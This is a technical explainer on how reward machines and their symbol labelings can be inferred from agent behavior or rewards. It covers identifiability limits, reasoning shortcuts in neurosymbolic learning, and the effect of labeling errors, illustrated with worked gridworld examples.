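Different reward machines can explain the same behavior, so Shehab and colleagues aim to find one that is policy-equivalent to the true machine and has as few nodes as possible. Two reward machines, each with its labeling function, are policy-equivalent in an environment if their optimal agents act with the same probabilities in every state after every history.

Two policy-equivalent machines can suggest quite different motives. The machine for "coffee, then office" pays 1 for the delivery and nothing else. Now assign a number Φ(u) to each node u and add γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) to the reward for every step from node u to node u′. With γ = 0.9, Φ(u₁) = 1 and Φ = 0 for the other two nodes, the rewards become:

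| Event | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the coffee machine | 0 | 0.9 |
| Each further step before delivery | 0 | −0.1 |
| Delivering the coffee | 1 | 0 |

Under both machines, an agent that delivers the coffee k steps after collecting it gets a total discounted reward of 0.9^k, measured from the time of collection. For k = 2, the original machine gives 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 and the new one gives 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.81. If the agent never delivers, both totals are zero. The two agents therefore behave identically, though someone who read only the new machine might think its agent likes collecting coffee and dislikes carrying it.

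This change is called potential shaping, and Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that it never alters which policies are optimal. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed that what else behavior leaves undetermined depends on the kind of agent. An agent that always takes a best action reveals only which actions are best. Shehab and colleagues assume instead that the agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. Such an agent takes every action with some probability, and these probabilities also show how much better one action is than another. Even so, Skalse and colleagues prove that two kinds of change to the reward do not affect its behavior: potential shaping, and any change that leaves the average reward for each action in each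 state the same.

With the second kind, whether two reward functions lead to the same policy depends on the environment. Suppose a step to the right on a slippery floor lands the agent on cell X with probability 0.9 and on cell Y with probability 0.1. A reward of 1 for landing on X and 0 for Y averages 0.9, and so does a reward of 0 for X and 9 for Y, so the two reward functions lead to the same behavior on this floor. On a dry floor, where the step always leads to X, the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a reward function can fit the agent perfectly in one environment and yet give any average reward to the actions whose effects differ in another.

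Their proof allows the reward for each move to vary separately. A simple reward machine is more constrained, because at a given node it gives the same reward for arriving at any cell with the same label. The more cells share a label, the fewer rewards can fit the agent's behavior in one environment but mislead in another. Skalse and colleagues also suggest that observing behavior in several environments could reduce the ambiguity.

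### Inferring the labels as well

In 2026, Shehab and colleagues removed the labels from the input. The observer now knows the agent's history policy, which is how it acts in each cell after each sequence of cells. The lemma still holds, with sequences of cells in place of sequences of labels. But the machine and the labels are now both unknown, and each negative example is evidence about both.

Suppose that the rooms are the quarters of the grid, clockwise from A in the north-west, and that the cells are numbered from 1 to 16 row by row. In one run, the agent starts at cell 6, in room A, and steps right to cell 7, in room B. Room C is next, so it tends to go down. In another run, it starts at cell 11, in room C, and steps up to cell 7. It still has to begin its round with room A, so it tends to go left. The histories (6, 7) and (11, 7) must therefore end in different nodes. This means that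 cells 6 and 11 have different labels, because otherwise the machine would have read the same two labels in both runs and reached the same node, as in the proof about the vocabulary {end}.

An agent's behavior cannot show directly that two cells have the *same* label, because each negative example could still be satisfied if every cell had its own label. The solver gives cells 5 and 6 the same label because only four are available and the other three rooms use three of them.

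The solver works with two sets of variables. One set records whether label p moves the machine from node i to node j, and the other records whether cell k has label p. With four nodes, four labels and 16 cells, there are 64 variables of each kind. Together they determine a matrix Mₖ for each cell k, whose entry in row j and column i is 1 if entering cell k moves the machine from node i to node j, and 0 otherwise. A column vector with a single 1 represents the current node. After visiting the cells k₁, …, kₜ, the machine is at the node

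v = Mₖₜ ⋯ Mₖ₁ (1, 0, …, 0)ᵀ

For the history (6, 7), M₆ turns (1, 0, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 0, 0), and M₇ turns that into (0, 0, 1, 0), which stands for u₂. For (11, 7), both matrices leave the vector at (1, 0, 0, 0), which stands for u₀. Each negative example requires its two final vectors to differ. Further conditions ensure that every label leads from each node to exactly one node and that every cell has exactly one label. Cell 1 gets label 1 by convention.

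There are 4¹⁶ ways to fill in the machine's table and 4¹⁵ ways to label the other cells, so the solver starts with about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ candidates. Histories of up to nine steps eliminated all but 36. As before, the names of the three nodes after the initial one can be swapped in six ways, and so can the three labels other than label 1, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 solutions. Every solution groups the cells into the true rooms and puts the rooms in the true order. The result was the same when Shehab and colleagues gave the rooms irregular shapes, like Tetris pieces, so the method doesn't require each room to be a neat block.

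The histories produced about 414 million negative examples, more than the solver needed. The researchers grouped them by the cell in which they end and drew 5,000 at random from each group, for a total of at most 80,000 across the 16 cells, or about one in every 5,000 examples.

In the second task, a warehouse robot must travel back and forth between a pickup point in one corner and a drop-off point in the opposite corner while avoiding four dangerous cells. Histories of up to nine steps left 12 solutions, all of them the true solution with its names changed. They give separate labels to the pickup point, the drop-off point and the dangerous cells, and a fourth label to everything else. With one label fixed, the other three can swap names in six ways, so one would expect 12 solutions from a machine with three nodes.

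The counts also imply that the solver started with the correct number of labels. With a fifth label in the patrol task, it could have left the label unused and filled in that label's transitions arbitrarily, or split a room in two, and there would have been far more than 36 solutions.

### How long the histories must be

Nine steps might not be enough for another task, because an agent could behave as if it had a simple goal for nine steps and then do something new. Shehab and colleagues prove that there is a limit to how long an observer has to wait. If the environment has |S| states and the true machine has at most u_max nodes, then histories of length

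|S| × u_max²

are sufficient. Longer ones can't rule out any candidate that has survived. For the patrol task the limit is 16 × 4² = 256.

The proof runs the true machine and a candidate side by side. At each step, the situation consists of the agent's cell, the true machine's node and the candidate's node, so at most |S| × u_max² situations are possible. A longer history must contain some situation twice. Cutting out everything between the two occurrences leaves a possible history that ends in the same situation. Suppose the candidate fails on a pair of long histories by putting them in the same node although the agent acts differently after them. Cutting out the repetitions produces two short histories on which it fails in the same way, so the candidate would already have been eliminated.

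An observer could not use histories of length 256 in practice, because the number of histories grows almost fourfold with each step. It rises from 6,895 at length six to about 382,000 at length nine, and at length 256 it would have well over a hundred digits. But the observer can often stop early without knowing the right answer. If the solver has enough nodes and labels to represent the true machine, that machine satisfies the conditions and is never ruled out. So when the remaining candidates are all renamings of one another, the true machine must be among them, and further histories can't change the result.

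How soon this happens depends on the environment as well as the task. In 2025, Shehab and colleagues moved the patrol to a 3 by 3 grid with hallways between the rooms. The agent needs at least five labels to reach node u₃ in this grid, "A, hallway, B, hallway, C" instead of "A, B, C". They used sequences of up to nine steps, compared with six in the original grid.

Waiting until only renamings remain can also be stricter than necessary. In the block-stacking task, machines that differ in their nodes can still lead to the same behavior. The 2026 paper suggests stopping as soon as all candidates are policy-equivalent, but leaves how to test for this to future work.

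### Choosing which histories to examine

Most histories add nothing. If an agent in room A wanders around room A for another three steps, its node doesn't change, so the longer history can't produce a new kind of negative example. The observer doesn't know the rooms beforehand, but the surviving candidates offer some guidance about where to look. Shehab and colleagues use them in an active method, which asks about selected histories one step longer at a time:

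1. Solve the problem for all histories up to a short length, which leaves many candidates, and draw a sample of them.
2. Search for pairs of longer histories that end in the same cell, and let each sampled candidate predict whether they end in the same node.
3. Rank the pairs by how evenly they divide the candidates. With 200 candidates, the best possible pair has 100 on each side.
4. Look up how the agent acts after the 250 highest-ranked pairs. Whenever its actions differ, add the pair as a negative example.
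5. Solve again, and repeat with histories one step longer.

If the agent acts differently after the two members of a pair that divides the sampled candidates evenly, half of those candidates are wrong. If it acts the same after both, the observer learns nothing from the pair, because the lemma rules out candidates only when the agent's actions differ.

In the patrol task, using all histories up to length six left 1,152 candidates. The table compares the active method, which started from those candidates, with using every history up to length nine.

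| | All histories | Active method |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest length | 9 | 13 |
| Number of histories | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Negative examples | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for negative examples | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Average total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |
| Solutions at the end | 36 | 36 |

The active method needs 168 times less memory for the negative examples but only halves the running time. It took an average of 1,128 seconds to find good pairs, compared with 27 seconds to list all of them, and the initial solution at length six took about 2,350 seconds. The method also occasionally fails to reach the 36 solutions by length 13. With samples of 200 candidates, 29 of 30 trials reached them, and with samples of 100, 25 did. Choosing pairs at random instead left an average of 378 candidates.

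The difference was larger in the warehouse. More than 150,000 candidates remained after all histories up to length three, and the researchers kept 10,000 of them. With samples of 100, the active method reached the 12 correct solutions by length 12 in all 15 trials, while random choice had found nothing useful by length 20.

### What a recovered label is

In the patrol task, a recovered label is a set of cells such as {1, 2, 5, 6}. These cells all have the same effect on the agent's progress, since entering any of them moves the machine from u₀ to u₁ and changes nothing at the other nodes. The label has no name and no rule for deciding whether a cell outside the grid would belong to the set.

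Shehab and colleagues note that labels like A or B "could in principle" stand for areas with certain properties, such as cold and hot, or for landmarks, such as coffee and mail. Suppose that room A, in the north-west, has red walls and is the only warm room. "Red", "warm" and "north-west" then all refer to the same four cells, and the agent may have learned to start its patrol in the red room, the warm room or the north-west room. The method returns {1, 2, 5, 6} in each case. The history policy is also the same, so further observation in this building would not show which one the agent learned.

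Now put the agent in a second building, where these properties no longer coincide.

| Room in the second building | Walls | Temperature | The agent starts here if A means |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-west | blue | cold | "north-west" |
| North-east | red | cold | "red" |
| South-west | blue | warm | "warm" |
| South-east | blue | cold | none of the three |

The recovered labeling function makes no prediction about the second building, because it is a table whose 16 entries include no cells from that building. An observer could apply the method again there and get a new set of cells. If the agent starts its rounds in the north-east, the observer can compare the two sets and conclude that "red" fits both while "warm" and "north-west" don't. But the observer has to supply the idea of wall color, since the method uses only cell numbers. The comparison also requires the agent to pursue the same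 goal in both buildings.

A class of states thus specifies less than a concept does. Many concepts pick out the same class in any one building, but a concept such as "red" also picks out a class in every other building, including those nobody has seen. Likewise, touching the coin and reaching the end coincide in CoinRun's training levels. A perfect method for recovering labels would find this class of states without being given a predicate, but the observer would still have to choose whether to name it *end* or *coin*.

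### One proposition per state

An observer who doesn't know how many labels a task needs can always allow as many as there are states. A labeling function assigns one label to each state, so in a grid with 16 cells it can't use more than 16. If each cell has its own label, different sequences of cells have different label traces, so the vocabulary no longer limits which goals the observer can express, at least for goals about the listed states. The observer can then use any reward machine over the cells that needs at most u_max nodes.

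The drawback of allowing 16 labels is that the solver need not group cells that the agent treats alike. It may give cells 5 and 6 the same label, or two labels that happen to have the same effect, and either choice fits the behavior equally well. If the labels differ, what the observer learns about entering cell 5 implies nothing about cell 6, let alone about a room in another building. Limiting the solver to four labels at least reveals that the agent treats the cells of each room alike.

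A long state list is a problem too. Sixteen cells are easy to number, but in CoinRun every arrangement of the character, the monsters, the coin and the obstacles is a separate state. Most states would occur only once, if at all, so an observer would have almost no chance to see how the agent acts in the same state after different histories. Shehab and colleagues suggest learning the labeling function from images with the help of pretrained models. Such a model would have to identify which states are similar, because a numbered list doesn't include that information.

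### Conditions for using the method on a trained agent

The experiments assume that the observer knows the exact probability of every action after every history. A real observer has to estimate these probabilities, and the estimates will differ a little even when the true values are equal. If an agent turns left half the time after each of two histories, estimates from 100 visits to each will typically differ by several percentage points. An observer who treats the difference as real wrongly adds a negative example, and because the solver must satisfy every condition, one such error can exclude the true machine. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, the journal version of their first paper, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) extended the results for known labels to demonstrations from an optimal policy. Their examples include a robotic arm and data from experiments with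 mice. They propose a similar extension for unknown labels but have not yet carried it out.

The agent must also be optimal for an objective that includes the entropy bonus. Skalse and colleagues point out that human demonstrations are rarely optimal in this or any other standard sense, and a trained network may also have quirks. Suppose a network tends to turn left after passing a certain doorway, for no reason connected with its reward. By the lemma, a history that includes the doorway and one that doesn't must end in different nodes, so the solver will represent the habit as a stage of the task. If it doesn't have enough nodes to do this, it may find no solution.

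Shehab and colleagues distinguish memory that an agent needs because its task has stages from memory that it needs because it can't see everything. Their method is meant for the first kind. An agent that remembers seeing a cookie in the red room will look for it there, and so acts differently from an agent in the same place that hasn't seen the cookie. The observer would record this difference as a negative example and infer a stage of the task, even though the agents differ only in what they have seen.

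Some goals require no memory, and for these the first step provides no information about the labels. An agent that earns a reward whenever it stands at the coffee machine should act the same way in each cell regardless of how it got there. There are therefore no negative examples, and a one-node machine satisfies the solver's constraints with any labeling, including one that gives the coffee machine the same label as the empty floor. The second step must then identify the rewarding cells. With one label per state, this is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which gives a reward value for each cell.

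## Learning what symbols mean from rewards

An agent that receives rewards can use them to check its labels. Suppose it knows that its task is "coffee, then office", but not what coffee machines and offices look like. If a reward arrives at some step, the agent must be at the office and must have passed a coffee machine earlier. Many such rewards may be enough to learn the labeling function. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) presents a system that works this way. The designers supply the goal's structure, and a neural network has to learn what the symbols refer to. Goal inference usually works in the other direction, from known symbols to an unknown goal.

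### Predicting rewards from uncertain labels

The agent moves on a grid that contains a pickaxe, a gem, a door and a lava cell. Each item has a symbol, as does an empty cell, and exactly one of these five symbols holds at each step. The agent observes either its coordinates or a 64-by-64-pixel color image. It also has the reward machine for its task, expressed as a Moore machine, so the reward depends only on the current node.

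A neural network g takes the observation sₜ and outputs a probability for each symbol. Since the symbols are uncertain, the node is uncertain too, so the system keeps a probability for each node. It updates them at every step:

pₜ = g(sₜ)

qₜ = Σᵢ pₜ[i] (qₜ₋₁ Mᵢ)

rₜ = qₜ R

The row vector pₜ contains the probability of each symbol, and qₜ contains the probability of each node. The entry of Mᵢ in row j and column k is 1 if symbol i moves the machine from node j to node k, and 0 otherwise. R has a row for each node and a column for each possible reward, with a 1 marking the node's reward, so rₜ contains the probability of each possible reward.

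The three-node machine for "coffee, then office" starts at u₀. *Coffee* moves it to u₁, while *office* and *empty* leave it at u₀. If the network outputs 0.7 for *coffee*, 0.1 for *office* and 0.2 for *empty* for the first observation, then q₁ = (0.3, 0.7, 0). If it outputs 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for the second, the probability of being at u₂ is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, because the machine gets there only if the first observation showed the coffee machine and the second showed the office. The full result is q₂ = (0.27, 0.31, 0.42).

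If the agent then receives the reward for finishing, training adjusts the network to make that reward more probable by minimizing the cross-entropy, which is −ln 0.42, or about 0.87, for this step. Raising either the 0.7 or the 0.6 lowers the cross-entropy, so a single reward can improve the labels of both observations. Training doesn't change the matrices, because they contain the known task.

The agent learns to act at the same time. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm chooses actions from the observation and the node probabilities qₜ. Every 120 episodes, Umili and colleagues retrain the network g on the recorded episodes. The node probabilities are unreliable at first because g starts with random weights, and they become more reliable as its labels improve.

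### Why rare rewards teach little

One task is to visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order. Its machine has eight nodes, one for each set of items the agent may have visited so far. If the only reward comes at the end, the network learns very little from most episodes, because labeling every observation "empty" predicts the rewards of all unsuccessful episodes perfectly. A successful episode shows that the last observation was one of the three items, but not which one or where the agent found the other two.

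Umili and colleagues therefore give every node a reward that rises as the task nears completion. This task has four reward values, for three, two, one or no items left to visit. The first visit to the pickaxe now changes the reward immediately, while a visit to the gem doesn't. They describe this as potential shaping, which doesn't change the agent's optimal behavior but can help it learn much more about its symbols.

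Some symbols take a long time to learn even with frequent rewards. In *Visual Reward Machines* (2023), Umili, Argenziano and colleagues tested an earlier version of the system on a task where the agent had to collect the pickaxe and the gem in either order and then go to the door, without touching the lava. The door has no effect until the agent has both items, so the network can learn what the door looks like only from an episode that completes the task. The network's labels reached their best accuracy only after 800 of the 1,000 training episodes, when the agent had learned to finish. The network had predicted rewards quite accurately from the beginning, so those predictions were poor evidence that the labels were right.

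### Wrong meanings that fit every reward

In the 2023 task, the pickaxe and the gem play identical roles, so a network that swaps their labels still predicts every reward correctly. Umili and colleagues saw this confusion when they trained the network on simulated episodes of 30 steps each. It could classify whole sequences with top accuracy while its accuracy on single images stayed below 100%.

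Such a confusion is a reasoning shortcut. Let α be a map that replaces each symbol with some symbol, possibly itself, and let φ(x) be the machine's output on the label trace x. The map fits the data D if

φ(α(x)) = φ(x) for every trace x in D,

and it is a shortcut if it fits and changes at least one symbol.

In one example, there are three symbols, a, b and e (for "empty"), and exactly one holds at each step. A map sends each symbol to one of the three, so there are 3³ = 27 maps. The task is "eventually a and eventually b", and the agent learns at every step whether it has completed the task. If a run with the trace e, a, e, b completes the task at the fourth step, six maps are consistent with what the agent has learned. For example, the map that sends e to a and keeps a and b the same turns the trace into a, a, a, b, which also completes the task at the fourth step.

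Another run has the trace e, b and doesn't complete the task. The same map turns this trace into a, b, which would complete the task, so the run rules out that map and three others. Two maps remain, the correct one and the one that swaps a and b. Further runs can't distinguish them, because swapping a and b in the formula doesn't change its meaning.

Umili and colleagues call a shortcut unremovable if it fits every possible label trace. The exchange of two regions in the quadrotor experiment was removable, since a second demonstration corrected it. The number of maps that fit all possible data depends on the formula. The counts below include the correct map, so a count of 1 means there are no unremovable shortcuts.

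| Formula | Maps that survive | Count out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| eventually a and eventually b | a and b stay or change places; e stays | 2 |
| a, then later b | all three symbols stay | 1 |
| never a | a stays; b and e can each go to b or e | 4 |

In the second formula, the order fixes a and b. Mapping e to a would make the trace e, b count as a success, and mapping e to b would do the same for the trace a, e. In the third formula, only a has any effect, so the learner can recognize what to avoid but can't tell b from an empty cell.

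The 2024 experiments used five symbols, which allow 5⁵ = 3,125 maps. In the next table, the first four tasks form one class, and the last four, which all include something to avoid, form another.

| Task | Surviving maps | Ambiguity among the symbols in the task |
|---|---|---|
| a and b, in any order | 54 | a and b can change places |
| a, b and c, in any order | 24 | a, b and c can change places |
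| a, then b | 27 | none |
| a, then b; also c at any time | 4 | none |
| a and b in any order; never c | 8 | a and b can change places |
| a and b in any order; never c or d | 8 | a and b can change places; c and d can change places or merge |
| a, then b; never c | 4 | none |
| a, then b; never c or d | 4 | c and d can change places or merge |

The averages are 27.3 for the first class and 6 for the second. Umili and colleagues conclude that symbols become easier to learn as tasks become more difficult. But the counts combine ambiguity about symbols in the task with ambiguity about symbols outside it. All 27 maps for "a, then b" have a and b right and differ only on c, d and e, which the task doesn't mention. Only four maps survive for the last task, but two of them give c and d the same label and a third swaps them. The last column therefore matters more than the count for judging whether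 a learner has understood the symbols in its goal.

Giving rewards more often through reward shaping doesn't rule out any of these maps. Symbols that can be swapped or merged always bring the machine equally close to the end of the task, so the agent receives the same shaped reward for either. Shaping can speed up learning, but only a different task or another source of information can resolve the ambiguity.

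A designer can calculate the counts before training, since they depend only on the formula. Checking every map for logical equivalence averaged roughly 400 seconds per task. The 2024 paper gives an algorithm that first tests the maps on traces of a single symbol, discards those that fail, and lengthens the remaining traces only where another symbol could still make a difference. This algorithm takes well under a second on average.

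### Learning the machine as well

The agents with neural reward machines earned nearly as much reward as agents that had the true labels from the start, especially when they observed coordinates. Agents with a recurrent neural network could remember the past but had no description of the task. They did much worse and often settled early on a poor strategy. A formula can evidently help a learner that hasn't been told what the symbols mean.

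However, the rewards can't show whether the agents learned the right meanings. If a task treats the pickaxe and the gem alike, an agent can swap the meanings of "has the pickaxe" and "has the gem" without losing reward, because it still keeps track of which item is missing. The mistake would show up only if the same network had to label observations for a new task, such as "pickaxe, then gem".

The difficulty is greater in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, where Dewidar and Umili no longer supply the task. Their system learns the matrices Mᵢ and R together with the network g, with the reward as its only supervision. It computes each row of a matrix by dividing a list of adjustable numbers by a temperature τ and turning the results into probabilities. A low temperature pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, so the matrices approach those of an ordinary reward machine.

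Dewidar and Umili tested the system on the same eight tasks, with either 5 or 30 nodes. They gave it the true number of symbols, five, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. It generally earned more reward than agents with recurrent networks, and the gap was largest for tasks with something to avoid. They suggest that this is because a violation brings an immediate and unambiguous penalty.

They measured success by training reward alone, which is weak evidence that the system learned what the symbols mean. If the system swaps two symbols along with their matrices, its predictions don't change, so there are 5! = 120 equally good ways to assign roles to the five symbols. At best, the system can identify the symbols up to renaming, as the solver of Shehab and colleagues does. It may not group observations by item either. When the task is "a, then b", the system can use one symbol for c, d and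 empty cells, and the two spare symbols to divide the empty cells into a left half and a right half.

High reward doesn't even show that the machine is correct. Visiting a, b and c in any order takes eight nodes, and "a, then b; also c at any time" takes six, so a system with five nodes can't represent either task as an ordinary machine. Yet Dewidar and Umili report almost the same rewards with five nodes as with 30. Perhaps the agent did well with a slightly wrong machine. Or the system may have spread its probability over several nodes, which lets it store more than five histories but makes the machine harder to interpret. A direct test of what the symbols mean would find the best match between the learned symbols and the items, then measure how often they agree on new images.

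### Finding events without symbols

Dewidar and Umili mention one earlier method that learns a reward machine and its labels together in discrete environments, from *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024). They describe it as inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that account for examples. They seem to have confused two meanings of the abbreviation ILP, because the method uses integer linear programming, which searches for whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear conditions. Ardon and colleagues describe a method that does use inductive logic programming, learning reward machines with a system called ILASP, but it needs a labeling function.

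Hyde and Santos start from reward conflicts, in which the agent makes the same move twice, with the same start and end states, but gets different rewards. The two walks in the office gridworld contain a conflict because they end with the same move, which earns a reward only after a visit to the coffee machine. Some earlier move must therefore have changed the reward machine's node. They call such a move a hidden trigger.

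The method looks for a machine with two nodes first and adds a node whenever the conditions have no solution. For K nodes, every recorded move has K² variables, each of which is 1 if the machine goes from node i to node j on that move and 0 if it doesn't. The two walks have six moves in total, so there are 24 variables. The conditions are as follows:

- every move has exactly one pair of nodes, and every run begins at the initial node;
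- the node after one move is the node before the next;
- the same move from the same node always leads to the same node;
- the same move between the same two nodes always gives the same reward.

Two nodes are enough here, but two different triggers would explain the rewards. The machine could change node when the agent steps left into the coffee cell or when it steps right out of it. A run in which the agent leaves the cell in another direction would favor entering as the trigger, because an explanation based on leaving would then need two triggers, and Hyde and Santos prefer machines with few changes of node.

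This method let them learn unknown reward functions in the office gridworld without a list of propositions. However, a trigger is narrower than the proposition *coffee* because it is one particular move. Stepping into the coffee cell from the left and stepping into it from above are separate triggers, and the agent has to experience both. The result does not apply to an office where the coffee machine is somewhere else. The method also depends on seeing exactly the same move more than once. This happens all the time on a small grid but almost never with camera images, which is why Dewidar and Umili use a neural network.

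### Shortcuts in other systems

Emanuele Marconato and others defined reasoning shortcuts in 2023 for systems that classify single inputs, such as images, rather than sequences. In these systems, called neurosymbolic, a neural network extracts concepts from the input, and fixed logical rules derive the answer from those concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews later research on reasoning shortcuts.

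Their main example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that swaps the two labels still makes the right decision every time, even if the training data contain every combination of pedestrians and red lights. The error becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network in an ambulance, with a new rule that it may pass red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

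The number of shortcuts depends partly on how much of the input the network processes at once. Suppose the input is two bits and the answer is whether they differ. A network that reads both bits together could turn each of the four possible pairs into any of the four, which gives 4⁴ = 256 maps. A map fits if it turns each pair into one of the two pairs with the same answer, so 2⁴ = 16 maps fit. One of these is the correct map, and the other 15 are shortcuts. If the same network has to read each bit separately, the only shortcut is to swap 0 and 1. Neural reward machines have this advantage because the network labels each observation separately.

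Marconato and colleagues also describe a reassuring result for the case without shortcuts. Under some technical assumptions, which the common probabilistic systems satisfy, any network that predicts the answers perfectly must have learned the correct concepts if no map other than the correct one fits. The designer can therefore concentrate on eliminating the other maps. (They subtract the correct map from their counts, so their target is 0 where that of Umili and colleagues is 1.)

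### Removing shortcuts with more data and more tasks

Adding a second task can rule out shortcuts. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a network reads pairs of handwritten digits and predicts their sum. The training set contains only two pairs: 4 and 5, which sum to 9, and 3 and 2, which sum to 5. The network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. If it can read each of the four digits as anything from 0 to 9, the number of maps that fit is as follows.

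| Training labels | Maps that fit |
|---|---|
| sum | 60 |
| sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| sum and product | 4 |
| sum, with two more pairs (5 and 5, 5 and 3) | 1 |

Marconato and colleagues state that the sum and the product together leave only the correct map. That is a slip for these two pairs, because swapping 4 and 5, or 3 and 2, changes neither the sum nor the product. Adding a third pair, 4 and 2, would leave only the correct map, since none of the other remaining maps gives a sum of 6.

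*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) explains why the third pair helps. The original pairs share no digits, so the constraints fall into separate groups, and symbols can change places within one group without affecting the other. A pair that contains a digit from each group connects them. But connecting all the digits is not always enough. If the answers were differences modulo 10, the network could read every digit as the next one, with 9 read as 0, and no answer would change.

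The same approach works for temporal tasks. A learner given only "eventually a and eventually b" cannot tell a from b, because swapping them leaves the task unchanged. Adding the task "never a" with the same three symbols rules out every map but the correct one. An observer could likewise learn more about an agent's symbols from several tasks than from one, if the agent uses the same symbols in all of them.

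Background knowledge can also help a network distinguish concepts. In the driving example, Marconato and colleagues suggest a rule that a red light and a green light can't both be on. If some images show a pedestrian and a green light, the network can no longer label the pedestrian as a red light. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) builds general knowledge about concepts into training as a preference instead of a strict rule. In its experiments, this helped only when the knowledge resolved an ambiguity that the task labels left. For example, a rule that applies equally to pedestrians and red lights would not help distinguish them.

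One remedy that needs neither labels nor new rules is to require that the network's concepts contain enough information to redraw the input image. This makes the network less likely to classify both 2 and 4 as the same digit, because that digit would not determine which one to redraw. But a network that classifies every 2 as a 4 and every 4 as a 2 can still redraw both.

### A few labeled examples

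The most direct remedy is to label some of the network's inputs with the concepts they show. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses one labeled example per concept. Its networks classify an input by how close it is to the labeled examples in the network's internal representation. Compared with a standard system, this raised the F1 score for the concepts from 4% to 96% on a handwritten-digit task and from 25% to 94% on a logic task called Kand-Logic.

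These are large gains for very little labeling, but the method requires each concept to form a distinct cluster, which is easier for digits than for street scenes. It also improved the concepts on a real driving dataset, but Marconato and colleagues list both this method and ordinary concept labels as failing to remove all shortcuts there. In the worst case, a designer who relies on labels alone has to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can learn the labeled combinations correctly and still get the others wrong.

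A designer can also let the network learn first and then use the labeled examples to name its symbols. This works if the network has only swapped the names, for instance by always reading 4 as 8 and 8 as 4. If it has merged two digits into one symbol, renaming cannot separate them. The five symbols that Dewidar and Umili learn could be merged in this way, so naming them afterwards might fail.

In CoinRun, one labeled screenshot of a coin without a wall beside it might be enough to distinguish *coin* from *end*. As with feature traces, though, the observer would first have to think of the coin.

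If labels are scarce, disagreement between networks can show where to use them. A method called bears trains a small group of networks, usually 5 to 10, on the same task and encourages them to learn different concepts that all give the right answers. In the driving example, the networks agree about green lights, whose meaning the task determines, and disagree about pedestrians and red lights. A person can then label only the concepts they disagree about. Marconato and colleagues report that this takes fewer labels than the usual ways of choosing what to label. Agreement is less informative, since all the networks may have learned the same wrong meaning.

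## When the labeling function makes mistakes

A network can learn from labeled examples which symbols a person has in mind, but it will still apply some of them wrongly, as any sensor or trained detector does. A single wrong label can make a goal inexpressible. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in an office of ten cells.

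| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | start | coffee | | | |
| Row 2 | | obstacle | obstacle | office | |

The agent earns a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to the office without touching an obstacle. Suppose the sensor is right everywhere except at row 1, column 4, where it reports an obstacle that isn't there. A walk through that cell can then produce the same labels as a walk that touches a real obstacle.

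| Walk | Reported labels | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| along row 1 to column 4, then down | {}, {coffee}, {}, {obstacle}, {office} | 1 |
| along row 1 to column 3, down, then right | {}, {coffee}, {}, {obstacle}, {office} | 0 |

Every simple reward machine gives the same rewards to two runs with the same label trace, as proved in the CoinRun section. So no machine over the reported labels can be right about both walks, however many nodes it has. (In Verginis and colleagues' version, the second walk goes through both obstacles, and its labels match only after one deletes blanks and repeats.) An algorithm that adds nodes until a machine fits could search forever, so Verginis and colleagues limit the number of nodes.

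An observer who doesn't see the rewards may not notice anything wrong. A competent agent always takes the first walk, so every run fits "coffee, then obstacle, then office". A method that favors restrictive formulas, like the dinner-table method, would select this formula over "coffee, then office" and infer that the agent wants to touch an obstacle on the way. The contradiction appears only if the observer also sees the agent after a failure. An agent that has stepped onto a real obstacle and back can earn nothing more and may wander, but one that has stepped onto the false obstacle and back still heads for the office. The label traces are the same but the actions differ, so the method of Shehab and colleagues for known labels would find no machine.

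Some wrong labels are harmless. If bringing either coffee or water satisfies the goal, and the sensor reports the water as coffee, a machine over the reported labels still predicts every reward. But an observer who doesn't know the goal can't tell which of the sensor's errors matter.

### How errors add up

Suppose a detector is right 99% of the time at each step and its errors are independent. The probability that it labels every step of a 100-step trace correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each of eight propositions has its own detector of this quality, the probability that all 800 labels are correct is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,100.

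These errors affect some formulas much more than others. If an agent stays away from the coffee machine for 100 steps, the detector raises at least one false alarm 63% of the time, and one is enough to make *eventually coffee* true. For the same reason, *always not decoration* comes out false in 63% of runs in which the agent breaks nothing. By contrast, if the agent visits the coffee machine once, the detector misses the visit only 1% of the time.

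A second stage gives only partial protection. In a run that visits neither place, the machine for "coffee, then office" waits for a false coffee alarm and then for a false office alarm. At each step it has a 1% chance of moving on, so it reaches its last node within 100 steps with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ − 100 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.26

An alarm is also weaker evidence than "99%" suggests. In an example from Parac and colleagues, two of the 108 cells in the office gridworld have coffee machines. If the agent is equally likely to be in any cell, the probability that a coffee alarm is correct is

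0.99 × 2 / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65

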